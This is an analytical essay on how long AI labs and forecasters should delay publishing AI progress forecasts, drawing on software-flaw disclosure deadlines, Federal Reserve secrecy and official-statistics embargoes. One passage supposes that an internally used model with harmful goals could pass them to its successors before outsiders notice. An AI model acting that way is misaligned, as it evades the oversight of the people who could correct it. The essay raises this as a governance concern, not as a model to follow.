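He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Once developers reached the milestone, they could set the next limit. He also wanted shared rules for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone used them. PYMNTS reported that he set no first limit and no date.

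Others quickly raised objections, several of which Pachocki had anticipated. Companies train and test their models on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so a score of 0.8 at one company may not mean the same thing at another. Microsoft showed that a comparison is possible by reporting a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had special access to OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might need to report prediction error per byte of text instead.

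Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training, especially training to reason. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed almost all of that progress. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of OpenAI's trend might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but could not rule it out.

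The disadvantages of OpenAI's disclosure were immediate, while the benefit depends on an agreement that doesn't exist yet. Other developers could see from the figures how far behind they were, which, based on race models, could make them either more or less careful. The figures may also have impressed investors, so OpenAI's motives may not have been purely protective. On the other hand, Microsoft responded with a comparable figure, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, was among those who called on other companies to do the same.

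Companies could have exchanged the figures privately instead. But Belfield notes that competition law is more of a problem when a few competitors share commercially sensitive information among themselves than when they publish it or give it to a government. A neutral intermediary could reduce that problem, but outsiders still could not have criticised the measure, and negotiators might have adopted a limit that overlooked most of the progress between 2023 and 2025.

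Anthropic had not published comparable figures, and the law may have been one reason. According to Mowshowitz, the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December. If it had published them, investors might also have sued over their omission from its share prospectus. If that is right, securities rules can delay the release of an AI company's data even though they weren't written with AI forecasts in mind.

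Pachocki's forecasts will be hard to score even though they are public. He wrote that advances "could conceivably" come as soon as 2027, which would still be true if none came by then. His prediction about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is somewhat easier to score because OpenAI can report when a model reaches it, but people will disagree about which new abilities count as transformative. His forecasts would be more useful as a record if he had given probabilities and named a few specific results that would count.

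### Equal access to information

Fist and colleagues argue that much of the best information about AI progress remains inside the companies. They also think most leading developers in the United States and China already understand the general technical trends. If so, keeping those trends secret hides them mainly from the public and governments rather than from rivals. Pachocki's concession suggests that at least some figures help rivals. Fist and colleagues allow for such cases, since they would keep certain cutting-edge breakthroughs out of public reports. They generally favour public disclosure but don't want the law to require it for general information about AI progress.

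*Beware delaying public deployment*, written by the AI Futures Project in mid-2026, makes a related argument about AI models. Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it. If that model can do AI research, they can use it to build a more capable successor while the public still has an older model. Delaying public release for safety reasons then widens this gap without slowing the company's internal work. The post's example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public four months later.

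The danger in this argument is that an internal model that has harmful goals, or serves only a small group of people, could pass this on to its successors long before anyone outside the company notices. The public would see only older systems and have little reason to demand action. The AI Futures Project therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and its own use of the model. But delay can reduce misuse in the short term, and public release lets other developers use the model for their own research, which is "plausibly the biggest downside".

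If a company withholds both a model and its prediction of what the next one will do, outsiders lose the two best sources of evidence about where AI is going. If it withholds only the forecast, they can still learn something by testing the released model. The case against publication is weaker for forecasts than for models in one respect, because anyone who reads a forecast without technical details would still have to do the research themselves.

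Sharing a forecast with selected researchers and officials narrows the information gap for them, and it can be enough when the purpose is to check the reasoning. The AI Futures Project guesses that limited releases of models miss most of the benefits of public releases, partly because they do little to make society aware of what AI can do. The same may be true of limited releases of forecasts. Selected readers usually have to promise confidentiality, so they can't warn anyone else, and the author may choose readers who are unlikely to object. These readers also gain an advantage over everyone else, most obviously if they make financial trades based on the forecast.

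Ordinary decisions also depend on AI timelines. The AI Futures Project gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive up front and pays off over a career. Someone who has seen a credible private forecast that AI will soon do most legal work can choose differently from someone who hasn't. A 90-day delay will rarely change that decision, but if the forecast stays secret for three years, the second person could finish law school with a degree that has few uses.

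## When is a delay worth its cost, and how long should it last?

Delaying a forecast is worthwhile only if publishing it later would do less harm than publishing it now. For that to happen, someone must be able to use the time to reduce the harm, other forecasters must be unlikely to publish the same conclusion in the meantime, and the people who have seen the forecast must keep it secret. Even then, the best delay may last only a few weeks.

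### Conditions for a delay to help

Suppose a forecaster concludes that the filter many AI companies use to block help with cyberattacks will fail against the next generation of models. If the companies can replace the filter in two months, delaying publication until then could prevent most of the harm. If the forecast is instead that AGI will arrive in 2030, a two-month delay fixes nothing, and any race the forecast sets off begins two months later. A later start may be worth something, and the forecasters who told OpenAI that delaying GPT-4 further would reduce acceleration seem to have thought so. But the public also loses two months of warning.

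Almost any forecaster can use a delay to look for mistakes like the bug in the *AI 2027* model. But this takes weeks, so it doesn't justify a delay of a year.

The people who can reduce the harm need to see the forecast during the delay. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, shares unpublished flaws with trusted people who can help fix them. According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, these people include software makers, outside experts and operators of critical infrastructure. Too much secrecy can leave defenders uninformed. Anthropic at first required confidentiality from its partners in Glasswing, a programme that uses its Mythos model to find software flaws. The partners had requested this, but according to Tech Brew, Anthropic later let them share findings with security teams at other companies and with the public.

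Whether others will soon publish the same forecast depends mostly on the data behind it. Anyone with a spreadsheet can extend METR's published time horizons to 2028, so withholding that forecast achieves little. Outsiders can't easily reproduce a forecast that relies on one company's unpublished training results, although another leading company may have similar results.

Leaks can make withholding worse than publishing. A leaked forecast often reaches readers without its reasoning and caveats, and they also learn that somebody wanted to hide it.

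### A simple model of the best delay

The following illustrative model uses invented numbers. An institute has a sensitive forecast, and protective work, such as replacing the filter, is under way.

- B is the value of finishing the protective work before the forecast becomes public.
- a is the rate at which the work finishes. A rate of 0.5 per month means that it takes two months on average.
- c is the cost of secrecy per month, mainly the warning and outside criticism that the public loses.
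- r is the rate of leaks per month, and L is the extra harm from a leak.

A leak makes the forecast public, so it ends both the protection and the monthly cost of secrecy. If the work is complete by then, the institute keeps the benefit B.

Imagine that the forecast is still secret after t months and the institute is deciding whether to wait a little longer. The chance that the work is still unfinished is e^(−at), where e is 2.718. Unfinished work gets completed at rate a, so waiting brings an expected gain of B × a × e^(−at) per month. This gain shrinks over time, because the work is increasingly likely to be complete already. Waiting also costs c per month, plus an expected r × L from leaks, and this total stays constant. The institute should therefore publish after T months, when the gain has fallen to the level of the cost:

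B × a × e^(−aT) = c + rL.

Solving for T gives the best fixed delay:

T = ln(Ba / (c + rL)) / a,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If Ba is no greater than c + rL, waiting costs at least as much as it gains from the first day, and the best delay is zero.

If B = 100, a = 0.5, c = 10 and there are no leaks, waiting initially gains 50 per month and costs 10. The gain falls to 10 after ln(5)/0.5 = 3.2 months, which is therefore the best delay. By then there is an 80 percent chance that the work is complete. If leaks occur at a rate of 0.3 per month and each costs 20, the monthly cost rises to 16 and the best delay falls to ln(3.125)/0.5 = 2.3 months. That leak rate is very high, since it gives a secret only about an even chance of lasting 2.3 months.

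Adding up the gains and costs over the whole delay gives these net values:

| Length of delay | Net value, no leaks | Net value, with leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 29 | 21 |
| 2 months | 43 | 26 |
| 3 months | 48 | 25 |
| 6 months | 35 | 17 |
| 12 months | −20 | 11 |

Misjudging the length of a delay by a few weeks does little harm, but a year's delay without leaks is worse than publishing immediately. Leaks appear to improve the year-long delay only because they usually end it early.

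Slow protective work doesn't necessarily justify a long delay. With c = 10 and no leaks, the best delay is at most 3.7 months for any value of a. If the work takes ten months on average (a = 0.1), the best delay is zero, because each month of waiting gains at most 10 and loses 10. If secrecy does less harm (c = 2), the best delay for the same work is 16 months.

A more alarming forecast doesn't necessarily justify a longer delay either. If higher stakes double B, c and L, the best delay stays the same. An institute that wants to delay a forecast longer because it is alarming has to explain why the danger of publishing it has grown more than the public's need for the warning.

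Independent publication by another forecaster works like a leak, but it may cause no extra harm. L is then 0, and the best delay is again 3.2 months even if r is 0.3, because the other publication ends both the drawbacks and the benefits of waiting. The delay is worth 37 instead of 48, because the other forecaster often publishes before the work is complete.

The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It ignores the value of work completed after publication, even though a replacement filter would still be useful then. It treats each month of secrecy as equally harmful, although losing a month of warning matters more as the predicted event approaches. It also assumes that leaks are public, but a rival might quietly reach the same conclusion, and withholding the forecast would then keep it from everyone except that rival.

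It also assigns no value to postponing the harm. If starting a race one month later were worth more than a month of public warning, c would be negative and the institute would never publish, so someone who believes this is arguing for permanent secrecy. Finally, the speed of the work might depend on the deadline, which is the main idea behind disclosure deadlines for software flaws.

Nobody has measured any of these five quantities for an AI forecast. When people disagree about a delay, the model is useful for finding the factual disagreement behind it.

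### Fixed dates, milestones and publication by others

A fixed period is the simplest way to set the length of a delay. Everyone knows the publication date in advance, and nobody has to judge whether the world is ready. But the date doesn't depend on progress. In the example without leaks, the 3.2-month delay ends before the work is complete in 20 percent of cases. In most of the others, the work is complete before the delay ends, and the public waits out the remaining time for no benefit.

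Releasing the forecast when a protective milestone is met avoids that waste. In the same example, the institute always gets the benefit B, and secrecy lasts two months on average, so the net value is 100 − 20 = 80, compared with 48 for the best fixed delay. If the forecast can leak, the net value is 42.5, compared with 26 for the best fixed delay.

This comparison overstates the milestone's advantage, because the model assumes that the work can be done and that everyone can see when it is complete. Suppose there is an even chance that no replacement filter is possible. The longer the engineers go without success, the more likely this becomes. After 2.8 months without a replacement, the chance that one is possible has fallen to 20 percent, waiting gains only 10 per month, and the institute should publish. A milestone therefore also needs a final date. Without one, a company that likes the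 secrecy could keep the forecast hidden by never finishing the work.

A third option is to delay until somebody else publishes the same forecast. Once a rival institute has released it with the same reasoning, withholding it protects almost nobody. As the only rule, however, this could hold a forecast back forever. If six institutes have the same forecast and each waits for another to go first, none of them publishes. It can also be hard to tell whether the condition has been met. If a blogger guesses 2029, an institute that has reached the same date with data and an argument may still have reason to wait, because its authority may be what makes the date dangerous.

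An institute can combine all three by publishing when the protective work is complete, when someone else publishes, or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Security researchers have tried several such combinations.

### The 45-day and 90-day rules for software flaws

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells the vendor privately and publishes the details later, which gives the vendor time to write a patch that fixes the flaw. Publishing too early lets attackers use the flaw while users are defenceless, but if the researcher never publishes, the vendor may never fix it.

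CERT/CC publishes software flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It doesn't wait for a patch because people who find flaws and see no responsible process often publish on their own to force vendors to act. Its staff think that 45 days is a tough deadline for a large organisation and that a shorter one wouldn't realistically help. It can publish earlier when attackers are already using a flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later when the repair requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system.

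Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day deadline well known. In 2020 it published a flaw's details after 90 days by default, even if the vendor had released a patch sooner. Willis (2021) announced a change to "90+30", which combined a fixed date with a milestone. If the vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days so that users could install it. As Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* explains, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. Without a patch, the details normally came out on day 90, although the vendor could ask for up to 14 more days.

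The extra month did not solve the problem of slow installation. Willis (2025) described a delay that occurs before users can install a repair, when one company has it ready but the companies that build its software into their own products have not yet passed it on. Project Zero began a trial of announcing a flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it, while withholding the technical details.

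In November 2026, Project Zero returned to a fixed deadline. It now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has patched it, and the deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives three reasons, all related to language models. First, attackers now find flaws faster, and several parties are more likely to find the same one. Second, attackers can work out almost immediately from a patch how to attack computers that lack it, so keeping the details secret for a month after the patch protects few people. Third, Project Zero finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year, too many to negotiate individually with vendors.

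Three days later, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws that its Claude models discover. From 1 January 2027, it will aim to disclose critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and others after 45, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The company's earlier policy assumed that people wrote fixes at human speed and that others were unlikely to find the same flaws independently. Anthropic no longer thinks either is true, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

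Some researchers had already made a similar argument. Himanshu Anand, a security expert quoted in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, said the 90-day deadline relied on assumptions that no longer hold, including that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who has noticed it.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) instead left disclosure timelines open-ended by default, partly because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to repair. OpenAI kept the right to publish when it judged that doing so was in the public interest.

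| Policy | Deadline | What happens after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | No change |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | Details 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | No change |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 or 45 days, depending on severity | Earlier disclosure, with full technical details usually 30 days after the patch |
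| OpenAI, 2025 | None by default | Not stated |

All of these policies allow exceptions. Project Zero may publish at once if someone else has already released the details, and Anthropic may shorten its 30-day wait after a patch for the same reason. Both rely mainly on a set waiting period, which publication by others can cut short.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports Project Zero's argument that severity changes the damage to users but not the chance that attackers will find the flaw. Similarly, in the model, raising all the stakes together leaves the best delay unchanged. Anthropic's shorter deadline for serious flaws makes sense if vendors can repair them faster by putting other work aside.

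### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the choice of deadline for disclosing a software flaw. A public-interest body such as CERT/CC sets a protected period during which it keeps the flaw secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically takes longer than would be best for society, because its customers suffer most of the damage from attacks. If the protected period is shorter, attackers learn of the flaw and customers start to complain sooner, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

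The best deadline is therefore shorter than the one the vendor would choose. In some cases the vendor releases its patch exactly at the deadline. When Arora and colleagues also let the vendor choose the patch's quality, they found that a longer deadline doesn't always lead to a better patch. The deadline can be shorter still when some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature, but a shorter deadline can leave the other users worse off.

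To add this effect to the simpler model above, suppose a one-month deadline doubled the speed of the protective work, from a = 0.5 to a = 1. Without leaks, the one-month delay would then have a net value of 53, more than the best delay achieves at the original speed.

The main statistical evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), which used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. This supports the idea that publicity puts pressure on vendors, but a deadline that is still weeks away may have a weaker effect than publication itself. The data also long predate AI tools that can find flaws or write patches.

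Project Zero's record is consistent with deadlines speeding up repairs. In January 2020 the team said that vendors had met its 90-day deadline for 97.7 percent of the flaws it reported, according to Security Magazine. There was no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, so it is unclear how many would have been fixed in time anyway. Vendors may also have put Google's reports ahead of more urgent ones. When Project Zero consulted vendors about its new policy in 2026, some warned that a harsh deadline would have this effect.

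Shorter deadlines help only if the people doing the repairs can work faster. Some vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change might lead companies to stop trying. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly predicted that the maintainers of free software, many of them volunteers, would eventually "burn out and give up". AI can help write patches, but somebody still has to test them and persuade users to install them.

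Organisations sometimes miss deadlines they set themselves. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in 2026 and found 10 that had passed the 90-day deadline without being disclosed, with another 168 due to reach it within 30 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Anthropic later gave maintainers 30 more days for overdue flaws of high or critical severity. That may have been the right decision for users, but it shows that an organisation can easily extend a voluntary deadline when its work falls behind. Default release is a much stronger safeguard when the author can't grant extensions, though that leaves open who should.

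### Why a forecast is different from a software flaw

Once most users have installed the patch for a software flaw, the details of the flaw are mostly harmless. Few forecasts have a comparable fix, so a developer who would rush after reading "AGI by 2029" in March would probably also rush if the forecast were published in June.

Often, no single recipient of a forecast can fix the problem it describes. Project Zero can report a software flaw to the company that makes the program, and that company can change the code. A forecast that two rival companies will reach AGI within weeks of each other concerns both companies, their investors and several governments, none of which can remove the danger alone. Telling the two companies in confidence might start the race that the delay was supposed to prevent. Proposals for coordinated disclosure of AI capabilities are meant to settle in advance who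 should receive such warnings.

A deadline also pushes a vendor to act because it doesn't want an unrepaired flaw made public. Forecasts may not create the same pressure. An AI company might welcome a published forecast that it will reach AGI first, since this could attract investors and staff. If publication mainly harms people outside the company, an approaching deadline gives the company no added reason to hurry its safety work.

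Disagreements about a software flaw are also easier to settle than disagreements about a forecast. A vendor can usually reproduce an attack within hours and confirm that its patch works. A company that receives an unwelcome forecast has no such test before the predicted event, so it can dismiss the forecast and do nothing until the delay ends.

Some forecasts do resemble software flaws. If a forecast predicts that a certain filter will fail, a few companies can replace the filter and test the new one. Predicted flaws in old banking software are harder to handle, because some banks may need years to replace it. A 90-day delay would protect only the banks that could act quickly, while the others would benefit more from an early public warning that helped them get funding for the work. Forecasters therefore shouldn't automatically copy CERT/CC's practice of allowing more time for difficult repairs.

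Project Zero recently shortened its software deadline because other people increasingly find the same flaws. If AI systems also make it easier to produce good forecasts from public data, withholding those forecasts will delay other people for less time. Withholding may still delay others when a forecast is based on a company's private results, as long as the company's employees keep those results secret.

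### What 90 days means at the current pace of AI

Several recent estimates suggest that the time horizons of leading AI systems double about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, for tasks that systems complete 80 percent of the time, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months in June. At that pace, a time horizon of 12 hours would grow to about 20 hours during a 90-day delay. Time horizons would grow about 19 percent during a 30-day delay, about 29 percent during a 45-day delay, and eightfold during a one-year delay.

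These figures depend heavily on the trend. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that rate, 90 days would cover a full doubling. At the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025, about seven months per doubling, 90 days covers only about two-fifths of a doubling. METR can't reliably measure the longest time horizons with its current tasks, so nobody knows whether the four-month pace has continued.

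Time horizons measure what AI systems can do, and the harm from withholding a forecast need not double each time they double. Project Zero will cut its deadline to a third of its current length in a little under 14 months. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would grow more than tenfold in that time. Project Zero chose its schedule by considering attackers and vendors, without trying to match a single measure of AI progress, and forecasters would have to make a similar judgement.

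Faster AI progress might shorten the best delay, and the model gives a rough idea of by how much. If the protective work, the harm from secrecy and the leaks all proceed twice as fast, the best delay halves, from 3.2 months to 1.6 in the example without leaks. If the harm from secrecy builds up twice as fast but people still do the protective work at the old speed, the best delay in that example falls to 1.8 months. Using AI to speed up the protective work therefore barely changes the length of the delay in this example, but it makes the work much more likely to be complete when the delay ends.

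Rapid progress also means that a forecast can be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A forecast finished just before the newer release and then held for 90 days would omit that model's results. The author could add a dated note about what had changed and leave the original numbers in place, so that readers could still judge the original forecast.

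An institute could limit each delay to a tenth of the time remaining before the predicted event, rather than delaying every forecast by the same amount, however soon the event is expected. It could then delay a forecast by up to 73 days if the event were two years away, but by only 9 days if it were three months away. Nine days is enough for a quick review but rarely enough to replace a safeguard.

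## What have delay rules for official statistics and forecasts achieved?

Nobody has measured how often withheld AI forecasts leak or how much harm their secrecy does, but other institutions have held back sensitive numbers for decades. The US Federal Reserve keeps its staff's economic forecasts secret for about five years. Statistical agencies keep new jobs and price figures secret until a scheduled time, and American news organisations have isolated their exit-poll analysts in a room for most of an afternoon. These systems have worked best when a few people saw the number for a short time without being able to contact anyone, and less well when they relied on promises of secrecy.

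### The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts

The Federal Reserve's staff forecast growth, inflation and other economic figures before each meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The Fed publishes these forecasts about five years later. The usual reasons for the delay are that it lets staff give the committee unwelcome forecasts without alarming the markets, and that it keeps traders from mistaking a staff forecast for a promise about interest rates. Committee members also publish their own, much less detailed projections four times a year.

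This secrecy matters more if the Fed forecasts better than everyone else. *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 2000) compared the staff's old inflation forecasts with commercial ones and found that the Fed had considerable information that commercial forecasters lacked. Some of this information still reached commercial forecasters, who treated the Fed's interest rate decisions as signals of what it knew and changed their own forecasts in response. A rate rise might suggest to them that the Fed expected more inflation than they did. Romer and Romer think this could explain why long-term interest rates typically go up when the Fed tightens policy.

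Similarly, if an AI company keeps a forecast of rapid progress to itself but acts on it by ordering far more chips or moving half its researchers to one project, rivals may guess what it expects.

The Fed's advantage has also shrunk. D'Agostino and Whelan, in *Federal Reserve Information*, extended the comparison to 2001 and found that the staff's forecasts had become much less accurate relative to private ones since 1991. The Fed still did better over the very near term, but its lead had steadily shrunk at one year, the horizon that matters most for policy. A fixed delay can therefore stay in place after the private information it protects has lost most of its value.

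In 2015 the Federal Reserve accidentally published a set of staff forecasts almost five years early. The forecasts, prepared for the Federal Open Market Committee's meeting on 16 and 17 June, went online on 29 June in a package of files for one of the Fed's economic models (Federal Reserve, *Staff economic projections for the June 16-17, 2015, FOMC meeting inadvertently included*, 2015). Nobody at the Fed noticed for about three weeks, until one of its economists came across them, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Fed Forecasts Leaked 5 Years Early*. The Fed left the files online and published the figures in a table, but some of the entries were wrong. It released a corrected table the same evening (Federal Reserve, 2015).

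The Fed staff's forecasts were gloomy about growth and inflation, and included a quarter-point rise in interest rates that year. Reuters' *Fed staff sees one US rate hike year inflation stuck low gear* (2015) called the release a gaffe that drew criticism of the Fed's ability to keep secrets. But private economists found nothing surprising in the forecasts, Fox Business' *Federal Reserve* reported. So forecasts that the Fed meant to keep secret until about 2020 did no obvious damage when they appeared 12 days after the meeting. This is weak evidence against the delay, because the forecasts were close to what economists already believed, and a forecast far from the consensus would be more likely to cause trouble.

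### How later publication changes a discussion

Secrecy may also affect the quality of the forecasts and of the debate about them. The Fed had recorded the committee's meetings for years, but most members did not know until 1993 that it kept transcripts. The Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts with a delay of about five years. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used this change as a natural experiment.

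Economists expect such a change to have two effects. Members who know that outsiders will read their words may prepare more thoroughly (the discipline effect), but they may also avoid unusual opinions that could embarrass them later (the conformity effect). Both effects should be stronger in newer members, who have more of a reputation to build. Hansen and colleagues therefore used software that identifies topics in text to compare how newer and more experienced members changed after 1993.

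They found evidence of both effects. To judge which was larger, they measured how much each member influenced the rest of the discussion. The results suggested that the benefits of discipline outweighed the harm from conformity.

Releasing AI forecasts by default might have similar effects. If researchers at an AI company knew that outsiders would eventually read their internal forecasts, they might check them more carefully, though some might also move their estimates closer to their colleagues'. A long delay evidently doesn't remove these effects, since the committee's members changed their behaviour even though nobody outside would read their words for years. But the Fed made only one change, so we can't tell from the study whether a delay of one year or ten would have had different effects.

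### Release times for US economic statistics

In 1971 the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for how it described some newly released unemployment figures. Congress began monthly hearings on unemployment, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote rules for releasing important statistics, as OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive 4* recounts. The current system dates from OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive on Compilation, Release, and Evaluation* (1985).

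The directive covers the main economic indicators, such as employment, consumer prices and GDP. Each agency publishes its release dates and times for the coming year, and can change them only in special, unforeseen circumstances, which it must explain. Monthly and quarterly figures should come out within 22 working days of the end of the period they describe. Until the release, the agency must keep its copies locked up. An agency must apply to OMB for an exception, so the delay is mandatory and release is the default.

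OMB wanted to stop people from trading on the figures before their release and to separate the figures from politicians' interpretations of them. It also treated delay as a cause of leaks, because the longer a figure is held, the more time people with access have to disclose it. Because delay also makes figures less useful, OMB warned agencies against holding them back by demanding too much accuracy. Agencies label early estimates as preliminary and revise them later.

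The president receives the figures early through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. An agency may also give others early access if they agree to its security conditions. Journalists can see the figures up to 30 minutes early if they promise not to report them before the release time. Agencies have enforced this embargo with lock-ups, in which reporters read the figures and write their stories in a secure room and can't leave or contact anyone until the release. It is unclear whether any US agency still runs press lock-ups in 2026, though the directive allows them.

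Under the 1985 rules, nobody in the executive branch except designated agency staff could comment publicly on the figures for the first hour after release. OMB's *Update of Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2024) cut the wait to 30 minutes, partly because markets absorb most releases within seconds and news stories appear well within half an hour. None of the 12 public comments supported the change. Several commenters feared it would make people suspect political interference. OMB has apparently made no changes since then.

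The drawbacks of this system seem small. The public usually waits hours or days for a figure that the agency has just finished, and agencies rarely publish late. Out of more than 3,700 releases in ten years, OMB knew of only five that unexpectedly came out at least half an hour late, and the longest delay was two hours. OMB noted that even these delays can make people suspect improper influence, because they don't know the reason at the time.

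### Trading before announcements

In *Can information be locked up?*, Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016) looked for signs that people had traded on US economic news just before its release. They checked whether buyers or sellers were unusually active, and whether the news would make their trades profitable. They found no evidence of such trading during lock-ups for reports on employment, producer prices and GDP.

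Bernile and colleagues found signs of informed trading before interest-rate announcements, while journalists had the Fed's decision under embargo. The 2014 version of their paper estimated the traders' profits at between $4.5 million and $210.5 million across all the markets and surprise announcements they studied. The range is wide because nobody can see which trades used inside information. The timing is more informative than the profit estimate, because they found no informed trading before the embargoes began.

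Two similar-looking kinds of restriction may therefore have performed quite differently. The lock-ups could still have leaked, because an insider who made small trades could have escaped notice. Interest-rate decisions may also offer more profit to anyone willing to break the rules.

Prices can move before a release without any leak. *Price Drift Before US Macroeconomic News* (2017) reports that for some announcements, prices began to move in the right direction about 30 minutes before the release, and that this early movement made up about 40 percent of the total adjustment on average. The study's possible explanations include both leaks and good forecasting with private data. The timing does raise suspicion of leaks, because half an hour is also the longest lead that OMB allows under a press embargo. However, research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Drives Informed Trading Before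 Public Releases?* (2016) found that careful analysis of public information alone could plausibly explain early price movements.

An institute that sees the conclusion of a withheld AI forecast appear elsewhere therefore shouldn't assume that one of its reviewers talked.

### When the rules fail

On the evening of Thursday 8 January 2026, President Trump posted a chart on social media that included employment figures due for release the next morning. The White House called the post inadvertent and said it was reviewing its procedures. Trump explained, "When people give me things, I post them." White House economic officials get the jobs report on Thursday afternoon, sign confidentiality agreements and write a summary for the president, according to AP's *Trump brushes off early posting of confidential jobs figures* (2026).

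The post had no visible effect on markets. It came late in the evening, when few people trade US stock futures, and it gave only total job changes since January. Saphir points out in *Some U.S. jobs data was posted early on Truth Social* that traders would have struggled to calculate December's figure, because the total included revisions to the previous two months. The lack of a separate December figure may have limited the harm.

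Early disclosure can in theory lead to fines or even prison. But Erica Groshen, who once ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told reporters that previous offenders had typically got "a slap on the wrist". The rules are especially hard to enforce against a president, because the agency heads who are supposed to control access work for him.

Data has also come out early for reasons unrelated to dishonesty or politics. In May 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made consumer price data accessible to 72 internet service providers before the official release time. This was one of three improper or premature releases that year that prompted an audit. *U.S. Department of Labor, Office of Inspector General Finds BLS Reduced Risk* (2026) reports that the bureau has since lowered the risk of such releases but needs to do more.

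In August 2026 the US Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau and the agency that calculates GDP, weakened a separate safeguard against political delay. It removed from its scientific integrity policy a commitment that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes", according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). Former officials told NPR that they feared political interference. OMB's fixed release dates still make it hard to hold back GDP figures without anyone noticing, but they don't protect research that has no scheduled date, which would include most AI forecasts.

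### Early access in Britain

Until 2017, British ministers and officials could see many statistics from the Office for National Statistics 24 hours before everyone else. Supporters wanted ministers to be able to answer questions as soon as the figures came out. The UK Statistics Authority, the independent body that oversees official statistics, replied that people should stop expecting instant comments. Its *Prerelease access to official statistics* argued that everyone in a public debate should ideally have the same figures at the same time. But Parliament had left the rules on early access to the government, so the Authority could only advise.

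John Pullinger, who headed the ONS as National Statistician, first tried to limit early access. In December 2016 he told the Authority's board that more people were getting it and that this was damaging trust. From 1 March 2017, fewer people could see the figures early, and for less time. Three and a half months later, he wrote in *Ending pre-release access to official statistics produced by ONS* (Pullinger, 2017) that the new controls were not dealing with the risks, and that the harm to public trust outweighed the benefit of early access. He ended the practice from 1 July.

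In his short letter, Pullinger mentioned wider public concerns and a letter to The Times from 114 academics and other experts, but he gave no measurements of leaks or trust. Research Professional News' *ONS to stop giving ministers preferential access to official data* (2017) adds that the decision followed reports of suspicious market movements before releases. As in the United States, those movements might have come from leaks, skilled forecasting or both. The decision did not depend on knowing which, because early access can damage trust even if nobody trades on it.

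Ending ministers' early access created a small problem. Employment figures sometimes came out on the day of Prime Minister's Questions, a weekly session in Parliament, so politicians on both sides might debate detailed figures they had barely had time to read. Partly for this reason, the ONS reconsidered its release dates. It could reduce the problem by choosing a different day, without bringing back early access.

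The ONS publishes a list of exceptions to the ban. It has eight entries for 2025 alone, including several for the Bank of England and others for crime, migration and population figures. Journalists stopped receiving secure briefings before market-sensitive economic releases in March 2020, when the ONS moved these releases from 9:30 to 7 a.m., an hour before the London stock market opens.

Other British departments may still give ministers and officials early access to statistics under the Cabinet Office's *Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008* (2008). The limit is normally 24 hours, but longer access is possible in exceptional cases. *Pre release access* (2026) shows that ministers and officials at the Ministry of Justice could see one study up to five days early. The health department, DHSC, explains that only the minimum number of people may receive the figures, and only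 if the public benefit outweighs the damage to trust. It publishes a list of recipients with each release.

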